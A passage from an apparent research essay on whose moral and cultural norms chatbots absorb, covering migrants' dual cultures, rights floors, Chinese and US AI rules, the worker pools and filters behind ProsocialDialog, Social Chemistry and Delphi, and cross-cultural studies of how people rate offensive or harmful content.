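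Migrants pose a different problem because they may take the standards of two cultures seriously. A woman who grew up in Tehran and lives with her boyfriend in Milan might tell a chatbot that she has lied to her grandmother about living with him. Her friends in Milan may think the lie is needless, while her grandmother may find the truth shocking. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that most used region or language to stand in for culture. They object that everybody belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, class and profession as well as nationality, and that the situation determines which of them matters. A chatbot with a single "country" setting would have to pick one culture for the woman, so it would do better to ask what she thinks the truth would mean to her grandmother.

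Guessing a user's country from their language is worse still. A message in Farsi might come from Iran, Afghanistan or Los Angeles, and its writer may have left Iran to escape the norms the chatbot would apply. Saffari and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o, asked in Farsi, says that a user can introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother but should think about how the grandmother will react. They count this as a failure to recognise an Iranian taboo. The advice is sensible for a user in Los Angeles, and the chatbot can't tell from the language alone where the user lives.

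More information would reduce these errors, but it could also cause harm. Leibo and colleagues list age, race, gender and other social identities among the things people use to judge what is appropriate, and warn that models with this information can easily learn to discriminate. The information could also put the gay man in danger if anyone else obtained it. In most cases a chatbot can ask about the situation without asking who the user is.

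### A floor of rights

The usual reply to the hard cases is that norms may vary only within the limits set by basic rights. A chatbot would then never tell the gay man that he is a disgrace, or a beaten wife that she deserved it, whatever the local rules. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar when they make the provider of the base model responsible for fundamental safeguards and leave the rest to those who adapt it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would follow conventions of civility only where these express respect, because politeness in caste-based or patriarchal societies can demand displays of submission.

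Deciding how high the floor should be is harder. If it only forbids encouraging violence, a chatbot may still tell the gay man to be ashamed. If it covers equality, it overrides many of the norms that make cultures differ. In the Iranian dataset, for instance, it is taboo for a wife to travel abroad without her husband's permission. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and spouses equal rights in marriage, so a chatbot held to it couldn't criticize her for going. Supporters of local rules should probably accept this. Manners, family duties and much else could still vary, but these supporters would disagree much less with people who want universal rules.

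The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the obvious candidate for a minimum standard that no single company or country invented. In 1948, 48 states voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. But it doesn't mention sexual orientation, and governments still dispute how far human rights law protects gay people, so the standard is least settled for the gay user, who needs it most. Walzer's argument is also a problem for this standard, because a community may feel its contested norms as strongly as those it shares with everyone else, and so regard the standard as a foreign morality.

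In practice, companies decide the minimum rules that apply across cultures and settings. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the constitution it published in 2023, but it was not required to. Leibo and colleagues discuss an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and find no general answer to whether the base model's provider should prevent this. They hope that involving the affected communities would help decide what providers should prevent.

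Tan and colleagues also want the people affected to agree on the standards, but the neighbours who condemn the gay man could claim to be affected as well. If each of them has a veto, they can block any standard that protects him, and if they can outvote him, they may adopt standards that condemn him. Tan and colleagues prefer contractualist methods to adding up preferences. These methods look for principles that people could justify to one another. On that test, his neighbours' disgust is a poor reason to make him live in shame, however many of them feel it. This test seems a better basis for a floor than a vote, although somebody has to judge which reasons count.

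### Governments as norm-setters

Governments can enforce a floor, but they can also impose the norms that a floor should guard against. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require providers and users to respect social morality and ethics. They must also "adhere to the core socialist values", as worded in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The government's list of twelve such values includes civility, equality and friendship. Words that broad could support many different replies to a harmful remark, so much depends on how officials interpret them.

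China has since added rules for human-like AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the government's December 2025 draft might cover only companion apps or virtually all chatbots, depending on how officials defined its scope. Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it came into force on 15 July. According to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover ordinary customer-service bots.

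A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. Article 8 restricts what the services may generate, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The draft also required them to keep to socialist core values, as heise online's *China* reported, a duty the 2023 rules already impose on generative AI. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the final measures' stated aims, which include protecting individuals' legitimate rights, national security and the public interest. Users are most likely to confess something to a companion app, so these rules may affect replies to harmful remarks more than rules for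 search engines or office software would.

The United States has instead set conditions on the models its government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma, which it says includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

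The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to customers other than the government. It lets a model express an ideological judgement if the user prompts it or can readily see that the developer built it in. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its system prompt or specification. The requirement is much lighter than licensing, but a company that trains one model for all its customers may find it easier to change that model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government.

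The order could affect how chatbots reply to harmful remarks, though it was not written with them in mind. Suppose a federal employee tells an agency's chatbot that women are too emotional to lead. The chatbot could say that the evidence doesn't support this, which fits the principle of truth-seeking. If it also suggested that the employee consider his unconscious bias, the agency could object that the developer had built in one of the concepts named in the order. Many people who write prosocial replies would consider that suggestion ordinary good advice.

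## Whose norms the datasets contain

The writer of an impersonal rule such as "You should look out for others" is usually an American paid by the task. Other people have already decided what that writer will read, what a good rule looks like and which conduct needs one. Those decisions also put norms into the dataset, and they may matter more than the writer's own opinions.

### From Reddit to a rule of thumb

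ProsocialDialog took 62% of its opening situations from Social Chemistry, a collection of about 104,000 one-line situations introduced in *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). About 32,000 of the collection's situations were titles of posts on Reddit's confessions forum, and 30,000 came from a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 were sentences from a set of very short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 were headlines from the Dear Abby advice column.

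Reddit users therefore supplied about 60% of the situations, but crowdworkers judged them. Readers of the second forum vote on who was in the wrong, and Forbes and colleagues left those votes out. The workers saw only the title of each post. One title is about not wanting to spend time with a sick girlfriend, and the workers couldn't tell from it whether she had a cold or cancer.

Forbes and colleagues told the workers to explain good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action, make sense without the original situation and apply to other situations. "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" was too specific. These instructions make the rules easy to reuse but remove the exceptions. A five-year-old may need to hear that families should make up after a fight, but an adult deciding whether to see a violent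 father again already knows that rule and needs help with when it stops applying.

The 292,000 rules don't form a single moral view, because several conflicting rules can apply to the same situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the examples include rules against injuring people, stealing, and betraying friends, as well as "It is OK to want to take revenge." A chatbot can't act on all of them, so someone has to choose among them later.

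### What counted as a problem

Kim and colleagues used Social Chemistry's labels to find situations in which the narrator was probably doing something wrong. They kept situations with a rule aimed at the narrator. From these they chose the ones where workers had reported cultural pressure against the action, or strong pressure in favour of it, presumably because the narrator was failing to do it. This left about 36,000 situations.

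The label for cultural pressure records how much pressure the workers, or people they knew, felt about an action. Forbes and colleagues separate this from whether the action is good or bad, and they found actions that workers considered morally neutral but felt strong pressure about. A filter that relies on pressure will therefore flag some conduct that is merely unpopular among the friends and families of American crowdworkers.

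Keeping only rules aimed at the narrator decides in advance whose conduct will be judged. In the punching example, this filter would keep the rules for the person who threw the punch and drop those for the thief. This makes sense for a chatbot, which can talk only to the person typing. But it also treats that person as the one who has to change, even when someone else in the story has behaved much worse.

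The other two sources brought in norms differently. The roughly 9,700 scenarios from ETHICS came with verdicts from that dataset's own annotators. For the roughly 12,000 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Kim and colleagues supplied rules against the stereotypes, partly to counter statements that help oppress minorities. These norms come from the researchers, not from a vote of the workers. That seems right, since few people would want a chatbot's view of racial inferiority to depend on which workers signed up for the task.

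A model trained on Social Chemistry's rules generated the candidate rules for ETHICS. For the 79% of openings that came from Social Chemistry or ETHICS, the suggested rules therefore came from Social Chemistry's workers, either directly or through a model. The workers who saw these suggestions could write their own rules instead, and often did, but a list of examples also shows people what sort of rule the researchers want.

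### The workers and their instructions

Kim and colleagues accepted only workers living in the United States or Canada, because social norms differ across cultures. This probably made the rules more consistent, but it excluded people living elsewhere. Social Chemistry's workers had similar backgrounds.

| | ProsocialDialog | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 212 | 137 |
| White | 73% | 89% |
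| Black | 6% | 7% |
| Ten years or more in the US | 97% | 94% |
| Liberal-leaning | 62% | not reported |
| No religion | 62% | not reported |

The ProsocialDialog percentages come from an optional survey that 85% of the workers answered. Of those who answered, only 20% leaned conservative and 29% were Christian. By comparison, Pew's surveys found that just under three in ten American adults have no religion. In Social Chemistry, 63% of the workers had no children, though some of the rules are about what parents should do.

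The instructions given to workers also convey norms. Kim and colleagues gave workers an example reply to someone who was refusing to talk to a parent. It began, "Don't you also want to have a happy relationship with your family?" and then suggested a nice dinner. This showed workers what the researchers considered a good answer to a family quarrel.

The validators later checked for incoherence and rudeness, but nobody asked them whether the advice was right, so a wrong answer in a kind tone would pass.

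Hiring workers from more countries might change the norms in the datasets less than one would hope. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that the people who commission annotation impose their own categories through the instructions, and that workers rarely get a chance to question them. Most of the world's annotation workers live in the Global South, unlike the workers discussed here. But if a company hired people in Nairobi and Manila and showed them the example about the nice dinner, their work could easily still reflect American family values.

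### Two pieces of advice

Kim and colleagues published sample dialogues from this process. The parent in the dialogue about monsters under the bed had lied because the child wouldn't sleep with them. The worker could have objected only to the lie, but the rules for the reply also include "You should allow your children to sleep on their own", and the reply says flatly, "It is not appropriate for your child to sleep with you."

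This would baffle many parents. In Japan, young children commonly sleep beside their parents. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gilda Morelli and her colleagues told Mayan mothers in Guatemala that American babies often slept in separate rooms, and the mothers reacted with shock and pity. A parent from either place could accept the criticism of the lie and still find the rest of the reply ignorant. The reply also gives no reason for the rule that such a parent could weigh, such as the child's age or a risk to her safety.

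The other dialogue is worse. A woman says she wants to cut ties with her grandmother and aunt, who cut her out of their lives after she had an abortion. The reply is that she should try to work things out, since "Family should always be there for one another no matter what." She answers that they threw her onto the street and never spoke to her again. The next reply expresses sorrow that they treated her so horribly, but also hope that she will eventually forgive them.

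If family should be there no matter what, the grandmother and aunt broke the rule, but the woman gets the lecture because they aren't in the conversation. She isn't a real person, since GPT-3 drafted her lines and workers revised them, but a model trained on the dialogue learns to give real women the same advice.

The safety labels suggest that many of the workers would have answered her differently. Only one of the three annotators thought her first remark needed caution, and the other two considered it ordinary conversation. The instructions allowed workers who saw nothing wrong to reply without any rule. The worker who answered her evidently saw something wrong. Because the replies were polite, the validators had no reason to send them back.

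### Do the workers' backgrounds explain the advice?

The advice about sleeping is roughly what one would expect from mostly white Americans. The advice about the abortion is more surprising, because a group in which 62% lean liberal and 62% have no religion might be expected to side with the woman. The model reply about dinner with a parent and the workers' temperament both seem to predict the advice better than politics or religion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers rated themselves 3.63 for avoiding conflict and 2.79 for assertiveness. Still, these are two dialogues out of 58,137, and nobody has tested either explanation.

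Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, then used regression to test whether the labels varied with the workers' backgrounds. Most of the correlations they found concerned how many people workers thought would agree with a rule or judgement. Women, city dwellers, people in larger households, people with more education and people in Democratic-voting states expected slightly more agreement. The largest coefficient was 0.104, for gender. Only the politics of a worker's state predicted how much cultural pressure the worker reported, with a coefficient of 0.023. Age and social class did not predict any of the labels in the main results.

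This result offers less reassurance about the workers' demographics than it appears to. When workers labelled an action as good or bad, they were instructed to record the judgement already in the rule, whatever they thought of it themselves, so their backgrounds made little difference. The question about agreement asked them to guess what other people think. Neither label measures the worker's own moral opinion or shows who writes which rules, which is where opinions can have the most influence.

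The regression also leaves out race and religion, and it infers each worker's politics from how their state voted, so a conservative in California counts as leaning Democratic. Most importantly, it compares Americans only with one another, and the Mayan mothers might disagree with them even if the Americans agreed about everything.

### The Moral Integrity Corpus and Delphi

The Moral Integrity Corpus, from 2022, contains about 38,000 exchanges in which a person asks a question and a chatbot answers. Workers wrote rules of thumb about the chatbot's answers, whereas the rules in ProsocialDialog are about what users say. Kim and colleagues trained one version of Canary on the Moral Integrity Corpus first, and it chose the right safety label 74.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a version trained first on Social Chemistry.

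The other resource is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used it to train Delphi, which takes a short description of an action and returns a judgement. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The public sent its online demo more than four million queries.

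The Norm Bank is much less varied than its size suggests. About 1.5 million of its judgements come from Social Chemistry, and another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, which itself builds on Social Chemistry (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). Together they make up about 97% of the collection. The rest comes from ETHICS and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, ProsocialDialog's other two sources. The best version of Canary started from Delphi, so it learned from the same few groups of workers twice.

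Delphi's judgements matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. This measures how well Delphi predicts those workers, and a model with better morals than theirs would score lower. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing tests likewise focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios. The same workers therefore often supply the judgements used both to train a model and to test it.

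### Can a crowd be right about morality?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole idea of getting morality from a crowd. Delphi learns from pairs of a situation *s* and a worker's judgement *j*. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

over all the pairs. At best, p(j | s) then equals the share of workers who would give judgement *j*. If 70% of them think an action is wrong, a perfectly trained model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7. When it has to give one answer and picks the likeliest, the other 30% disappear.

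In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the guesses in a contest to judge an ox's weight averaged out very close to the true figure. Talat and colleagues argue that treating moral judgements the same way is a category error, because morality, unlike an ox's weight, has no answer that anyone can check. The average moral judgement usually reflects the majority or the status quo. They give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which most people accept in some parts of Europe.

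The objection works even for someone who believes that moral questions do have right answers. Suppose each guess is the truth plus a bias *b* that everyone shares plus a personal error *e*. The average of *n* guesses is

truth + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the personal errors are independent and balance out, a bigger crowd shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves the shared bias *b* unchanged. Galton's crowd did well because it had little shared bias about the weight of oxen. When people grew up with the same prejudice, asking more of them won't remove it from the average.

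Talat and colleagues also think that averaging leaves out how moral views improve. Americans came to reject slavery because some people argued against what most others accepted. A user can't argue with a dataset, and no one in particular is accountable for its verdicts. They call this "populism without democracy". In the 2022 version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, they add that such a model can only mimic a particular population as it was when the data was collected.

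Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples on two grounds. Abstract principles often conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, and AI systems struggle to apply them to real situations. They also argue that starting from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The first point is good. The second is harder to accept because researchers chose the forums, the form of the rules and the instructions for Social Chemistry. Jiang and colleagues do admit that some such choices were unavoidable.

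They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find moral principles by looking for patterns in people's judgements. But Rawls meant the considered judgements of competent judges, who were well informed, reasonable and sympathetic and had nothing to gain from the outcome. A crowdworker who has only a one-line title to go on and other tasks waiting doesn't obviously meet those conditions.

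In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues largely concede the point about shared prejudice. They accept that a model trained only on crowd judgements will pick up the crowd's biases, and they recommend combining such judgements with principles of justice that can overrule them. Rawls similarly held that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies only one of them. They also describe Delphi's purpose more narrowly than before, changing it from predicting "people's ethical judgments" in 2021 to predicting those of US participants, primarily educated and white, by 2025.

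That is an honest description of Delphi, but it doesn't justify a chatbot using the same data to give advice. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that produces moral judgements can't be purely descriptive, because calling an action wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it. This argument may not hold for Delphi, whose output can be labelled as a prediction. But the chatbot in the abortion dialogue tells the woman what families should do without any such label.

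### Do models match some groups better than others?

Today's chatbots learn from far more than these datasets, so their norms could differ from those of the crowdworkers. Two studies from 2025 used rules of thumb to find out whose norms models had learned.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, went back to the 400 Social Chemistry rules that 50 workers each had labelled. In August 2024, they asked 11 models the same question the workers had answered, namely what share of people would probably agree with each rule. There were five options, from under 1% to over 90%. For each demographic group, the researchers took the most common answer and counted how many steps away the model's answer was:

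distance = |group's most common answer − model's answer|.

This gives a number from 0 to 4, which Galarnyk and colleagues averaged over the rules. Nine of the 11 models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three to people earning under $30,000. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. The researchers conclude that models tend to match younger, wealthier adults.

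The finding about age is fairly consistent, but the one about income is less reliable. Only 15 of the 100 workers earned $75,000 to $100,000, and each rule was labeled by half of the workers, so the "most common answer" for this group often came from seven or eight people. For marriage and children, the winning group was also the biggest, and the most common answer in a big group is less likely to be due to chance. Because 83 of the 100 workers were white, the data provide little evidence about race.

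The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On rules from the confessions forum, the smallest Llama model was on average 0.77 steps from the workers' most common answer. When the prompt added a short description of each option, the distance rose to 2.56. The question again asked for a guess about what other people think, so a model whose answers match those of young workers reproduces their guesses about society, which may differ from their own morals. Although the rules are meant to capture common sense, the workers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032).

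*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) compared countries using the plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Eighty-eight people with ties to these countries wrote rules of thumb that the plots brought to mind, and GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots. A separate group of 56 people then rated the rules.

GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones for India, Iran and the United States, and slightly less accurate for China. But raters thought the human rules were more specific to their culture, and specifying the country for GPT-4o didn't help. A chatbot can therefore avoid mistakes about Iran by following rules that would suit almost anywhere, but those rules wouldn't be much use to someone with a specifically Iranian problem.

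Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's norms are closest to American ones. They had the model rate rules with no country mentioned, then rate them again as someone from each of four countries, and measured the gap between the two sets of ratings. On their measure, where 0 means identical, the gap was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. This shows that GPT-4o's default ratings resemble its own idea of how an American would rate the rules, but real Americans' ratings might differ from both.

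Those impressions can be crude. Answering as an Iranian, GPT-4o mostly agreed strongly that people discourage young bachelors from living alone, while the Iranian raters were divided. The raters lived in English-speaking countries, so opinion in Iran may differ from theirs. Still, a chatbot told to follow Iranian norms could scold a young man in Tehran for renting his own flat, even though Iranians may not agree on that norm.

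## How far judgements of harm differ between cultures

Iranian raters disagreed among themselves about bachelors living alone. If that is typical, a chatbot can infer little from a user's country about what the user considers harmful. Psychologists were comparing disagreement within and between countries long before the question arose for chatbots.

### Offence without a victim

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) examines whether people condemn acts that offend them but hurt nobody. Some psychologists held that people everywhere reserve moral judgement for harm, rights and justice. Others had evidence that people in parts of India also treat rules about food and dress as moral.

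The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the north-east. In each city they spoke to 30 adults and 30 children from a higher social class, and the same numbers from a lower one. In one of their stories, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, whether somebody should stop or punish it, and whether the act would be a bad custom in another country.

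These are the adults' average answers across five such stories.

| Adults | Someone should stop or punish it | It would be wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% |

The students were more permissive in every city, and the gap was widest in Philadelphia. There, 10% of the students on a University of Pennsylvania walkway wanted anyone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 80% of the people outside a McDonald's in the poor neighbourhood around the campus.

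The groups saw victims about equally often, and the class gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who called an act harmless but said it would bother them. The Philadelphia students said the acts would bother them in 65% of cases, slightly more than the lower-class adults in Recife (61%), but they didn't think their disgust gave them grounds to condemn anyone.

Haidt and colleagues suspect that people sometimes condemn an act first and look for the harm afterwards. One child who disapproved of the flag story suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. This is a problem for anyone who collects labels by asking "Is this harmful?", because a rater who ticks "harmful" may likewise be reporting disgust, and no one can tell from the label alone.

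In *Cultural Psychology*, on his website, Haidt recalls that social classes within each country differed more than Brazil and the United States did. That is true of the adults, but among the children the city mattered at least as much as class. Children in Recife wanted someone to intervene in about 91% of cases, compared with about half in both Porto Alegre and Philadelphia. Recife and Porto Alegre are both in Brazil, so nationality was a poor guide for the children too. The groups were small, and in Philadelphia the lower-class participants were all Black and the others all white, so the apparent class differences there may partly reflect race or religion.

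### Offensive language in eight regions

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a much larger study about language, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people with good English from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 items, nearly all social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive".

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset built from these ratings. It contains 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each one. Half were comments that earlier raters had tended to disagree about. Another 40% mentioned a gender, a sexual orientation or a religion, and the rest used moral language. The selection therefore exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary comments, but this matters little when comparing regions.

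On a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), people in the Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by people in Latin America, at 1.13. The lowest average, 0.80, came from both Oceania and a region that included China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but a study with this many ratings can detect very small gaps. Even the largest gap, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the standard deviation of the ratings within any of these regions.

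The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Two of these concerns, care and purity, helped explain the regional differences. Care is concern about hurting people physically or emotionally, measured with statements such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". Purity is concern about contaminating or degrading the body or spirit, which is close to the disgust that Haidt and colleagues studied.

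Davani and colleagues report small effects for moral values, although they describe the role of these values as crucial. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for Purity was 0.05. A country's average score on either concern had no significant effect. The researchers also estimated that 0.034 points of the regional effect pass through Care and 0.007 through Purity. A person's own values therefore help a little in predicting how they will react to a comment, but they leave most of the difference between regions unexplained.

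### Is country a useful guide?

In the same study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Some of the individual share must come from rating habits, because some people give high marks to everything. But even if half of it did, the other half would still account for more than five times as much of the variation as country and region together.

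D3CODE's agreement scores support the same conclusion. Out of a possible 1, agreement among people in the same region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement with people from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. A Western European's rating was only a slightly better guide to another Western European's rating than to that of someone from another region.

All these participants read English well and joined through an online panel, so they may be more alike than their compatriots. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, avoided part of this problem by translating the same 300 memes into five languages. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority verdict became that country's label. Two countries gave the same label 74% of the time on average. Random groups of five drawn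 from all the participants combined gave the same label 79% of the time.

Grouping people by country therefore added about five points of disagreement to the 21 already found in random groups. Some of those 21 points are cultural too, since the random groups contained people from several countries, but differences between individuals probably explain most of them. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, found much the same with 1,580 English posts and five English-speaking countries. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of posts.

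However, averages over hundreds of items can hide large gaps on one subject. The American and Chinese labels for memes about transgender people matched only 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from two coin flips. That figure rests on captions for three pictures and could easily change with more data, but it shows why a user's country can sometimes be a good guide to their view of a particular taboo, even though it is a weak guide to their opinions in general.

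Turning regional averages directly into rules would also be a mistake. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation shouldn't necessarily differ for a group just because it tends to call content offensive more or less often. The people a remark attacks may be a minority in the region.

### Judging conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot's reply can do harm without being offensive, so *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements of conversations rather than comments or memes. People judged the last thing a chatbot wrote in exchanges of up to five turns. Most of the exchanges came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, each of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. In the other, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept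 the ratings of 104 of them.

It can be unclear what in a conversation a rater should judge. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an example in which a user says they are fine, the chatbot says it is glad that everything worked out, and the user agrees. The chatbot then writes, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate, while another might think it a bad way to treat someone who could be hiding distress.

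In the American set, raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering topics such as harmful content, bias, misinformation and political opinions. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any question. About 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. All these raters lived in one country, so differences between countries can't explain their disagreement.

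Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed. But they also write the guidelines that raters follow, so their labels partly reflect Google's policy, and it isn't obvious that those labels should be preferred in every disagreement.

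More recent projects collect local judgements in local languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a picture with a short text, usually a question such as "Should I gift this?". The Korean and Taiwanese sets also include plans that begin "I am going to", which are closer to harmful remarks. Three local raters decided separately whether a model's answer was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate.

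Separating these two judgements is useful because one label can't record both. A clock is a harmless present, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so a model that recommends one gives a safe answer that many people in Taiwan would find shocking. If the raters had answered a single question about harm, some would have thought of danger and others of manners, and their disagreement would have looked like a difference in values.

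Agreement between raters varied a lot from place to place. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between about 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for prompts in English and about 0.5 for prompts in Korean. Language may not explain that difference, because a commercial supplier found the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers rated the Korean ones.

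*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, had three people from each country compare the same 50 pairs of replies using guidelines for that country. Agreement varied between countries, and the study takes this as a sign that no country has a single standard. Multilingual data doesn't always allow such comparisons. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) labels hate speech and moral concerns in four languages, but three of them had only one annotator each. A difference between the Persian and Italian labels might therefore come from the two annotators rather than their cultures.

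### What a dataset does with disagreement

When raters disagree, most dataset makers record the majority vote. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises this practice in Social Chemistry and several similar collections because it treats disagreement as noise, when arguing about norms is a normal part of any culture. Averaging can also hide disagreement. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test with simulated conversations in several Asian languages, has three local raters score each conversation from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and other qualities, and compares an automatic judge with their mean. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three scores of 3, but only the first set includes a rater who saw serious harm.

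Some projects remove disputed items. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two people from each country checked the items using yes-or-no questions, such as whether answering a query would produce harmful content, and the researchers discarded any item that either person failed on any question. The benchmark therefore tests clear cases but can't show how often people from the same country disagree.

Another option is to give each group its own label, as Bui and Lee did with countries. A majority vote within the group still decides each label. DICES keeps every individual rating and some facts about the rater, so later users can combine the ratings as they like. ProsocialDialog falls between these two approaches because its safety labels record some disagreement.

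The choice can reverse a label. Suppose 100 people judge the remark "I told my brother-in-law that my sister is seeing someone else." Eighty of them live in region A, where 30% see harm in it. Regions B and C have ten raters each, and 80% of them see harm. If n is the number of raters in a region and p is the share of them who see harm, the pooled share is

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

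If every region counts equally, it is

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3.

| Method | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all raters | (24 + 8 + 8) / 100 = 40% see harm | Not harmful |
| Weight regions equally | (30% + 80% + 80%) / 3 = 63% see harm | Harmful |
| Label each region separately | A 30%, B 80%, C 80% | Not harmful in A, harmful in B and C |
| Keep the full distribution | 40 see harm and 60 don't, with their regions | None until someone sets a threshold |

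The pooled figure is reasonable if 80% of the chatbot's users live in A, but misleading if the company hired people there because they were cheap or easy to find. Equal weighting stops A from outvoting B and C, but it also gives ten people as much influence as 80, which raises the margin of error from about 9 points either way to about 12. The equally weighted figure of 63% is therefore only just distinguishable from half.

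A chatbot that followed separate labels for each region would ignore most of the people who saw harm in the remark. Of those 40 people, 24 live in region A, where they are a minority, and only 16 live in B and C. This happens whenever a large region contains a sizeable minority who see harm, and the studies of offensiveness suggest that most regions do.

The full distribution of judgements preserves the most information, and a developer can use it to make a chatbot more careful with a remark that 40% of people find harmful than with one that 4% do. But the chatbot still has to send one reply. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes this point about shared safety policies, which can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely, so somebody must eventually decide how many objections are enough to act on.

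### Values, words and facts

People may label a remark differently because they have different values, understand the words differently, or disagree about its consequences. Ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, but a chatbot should handle them differently.

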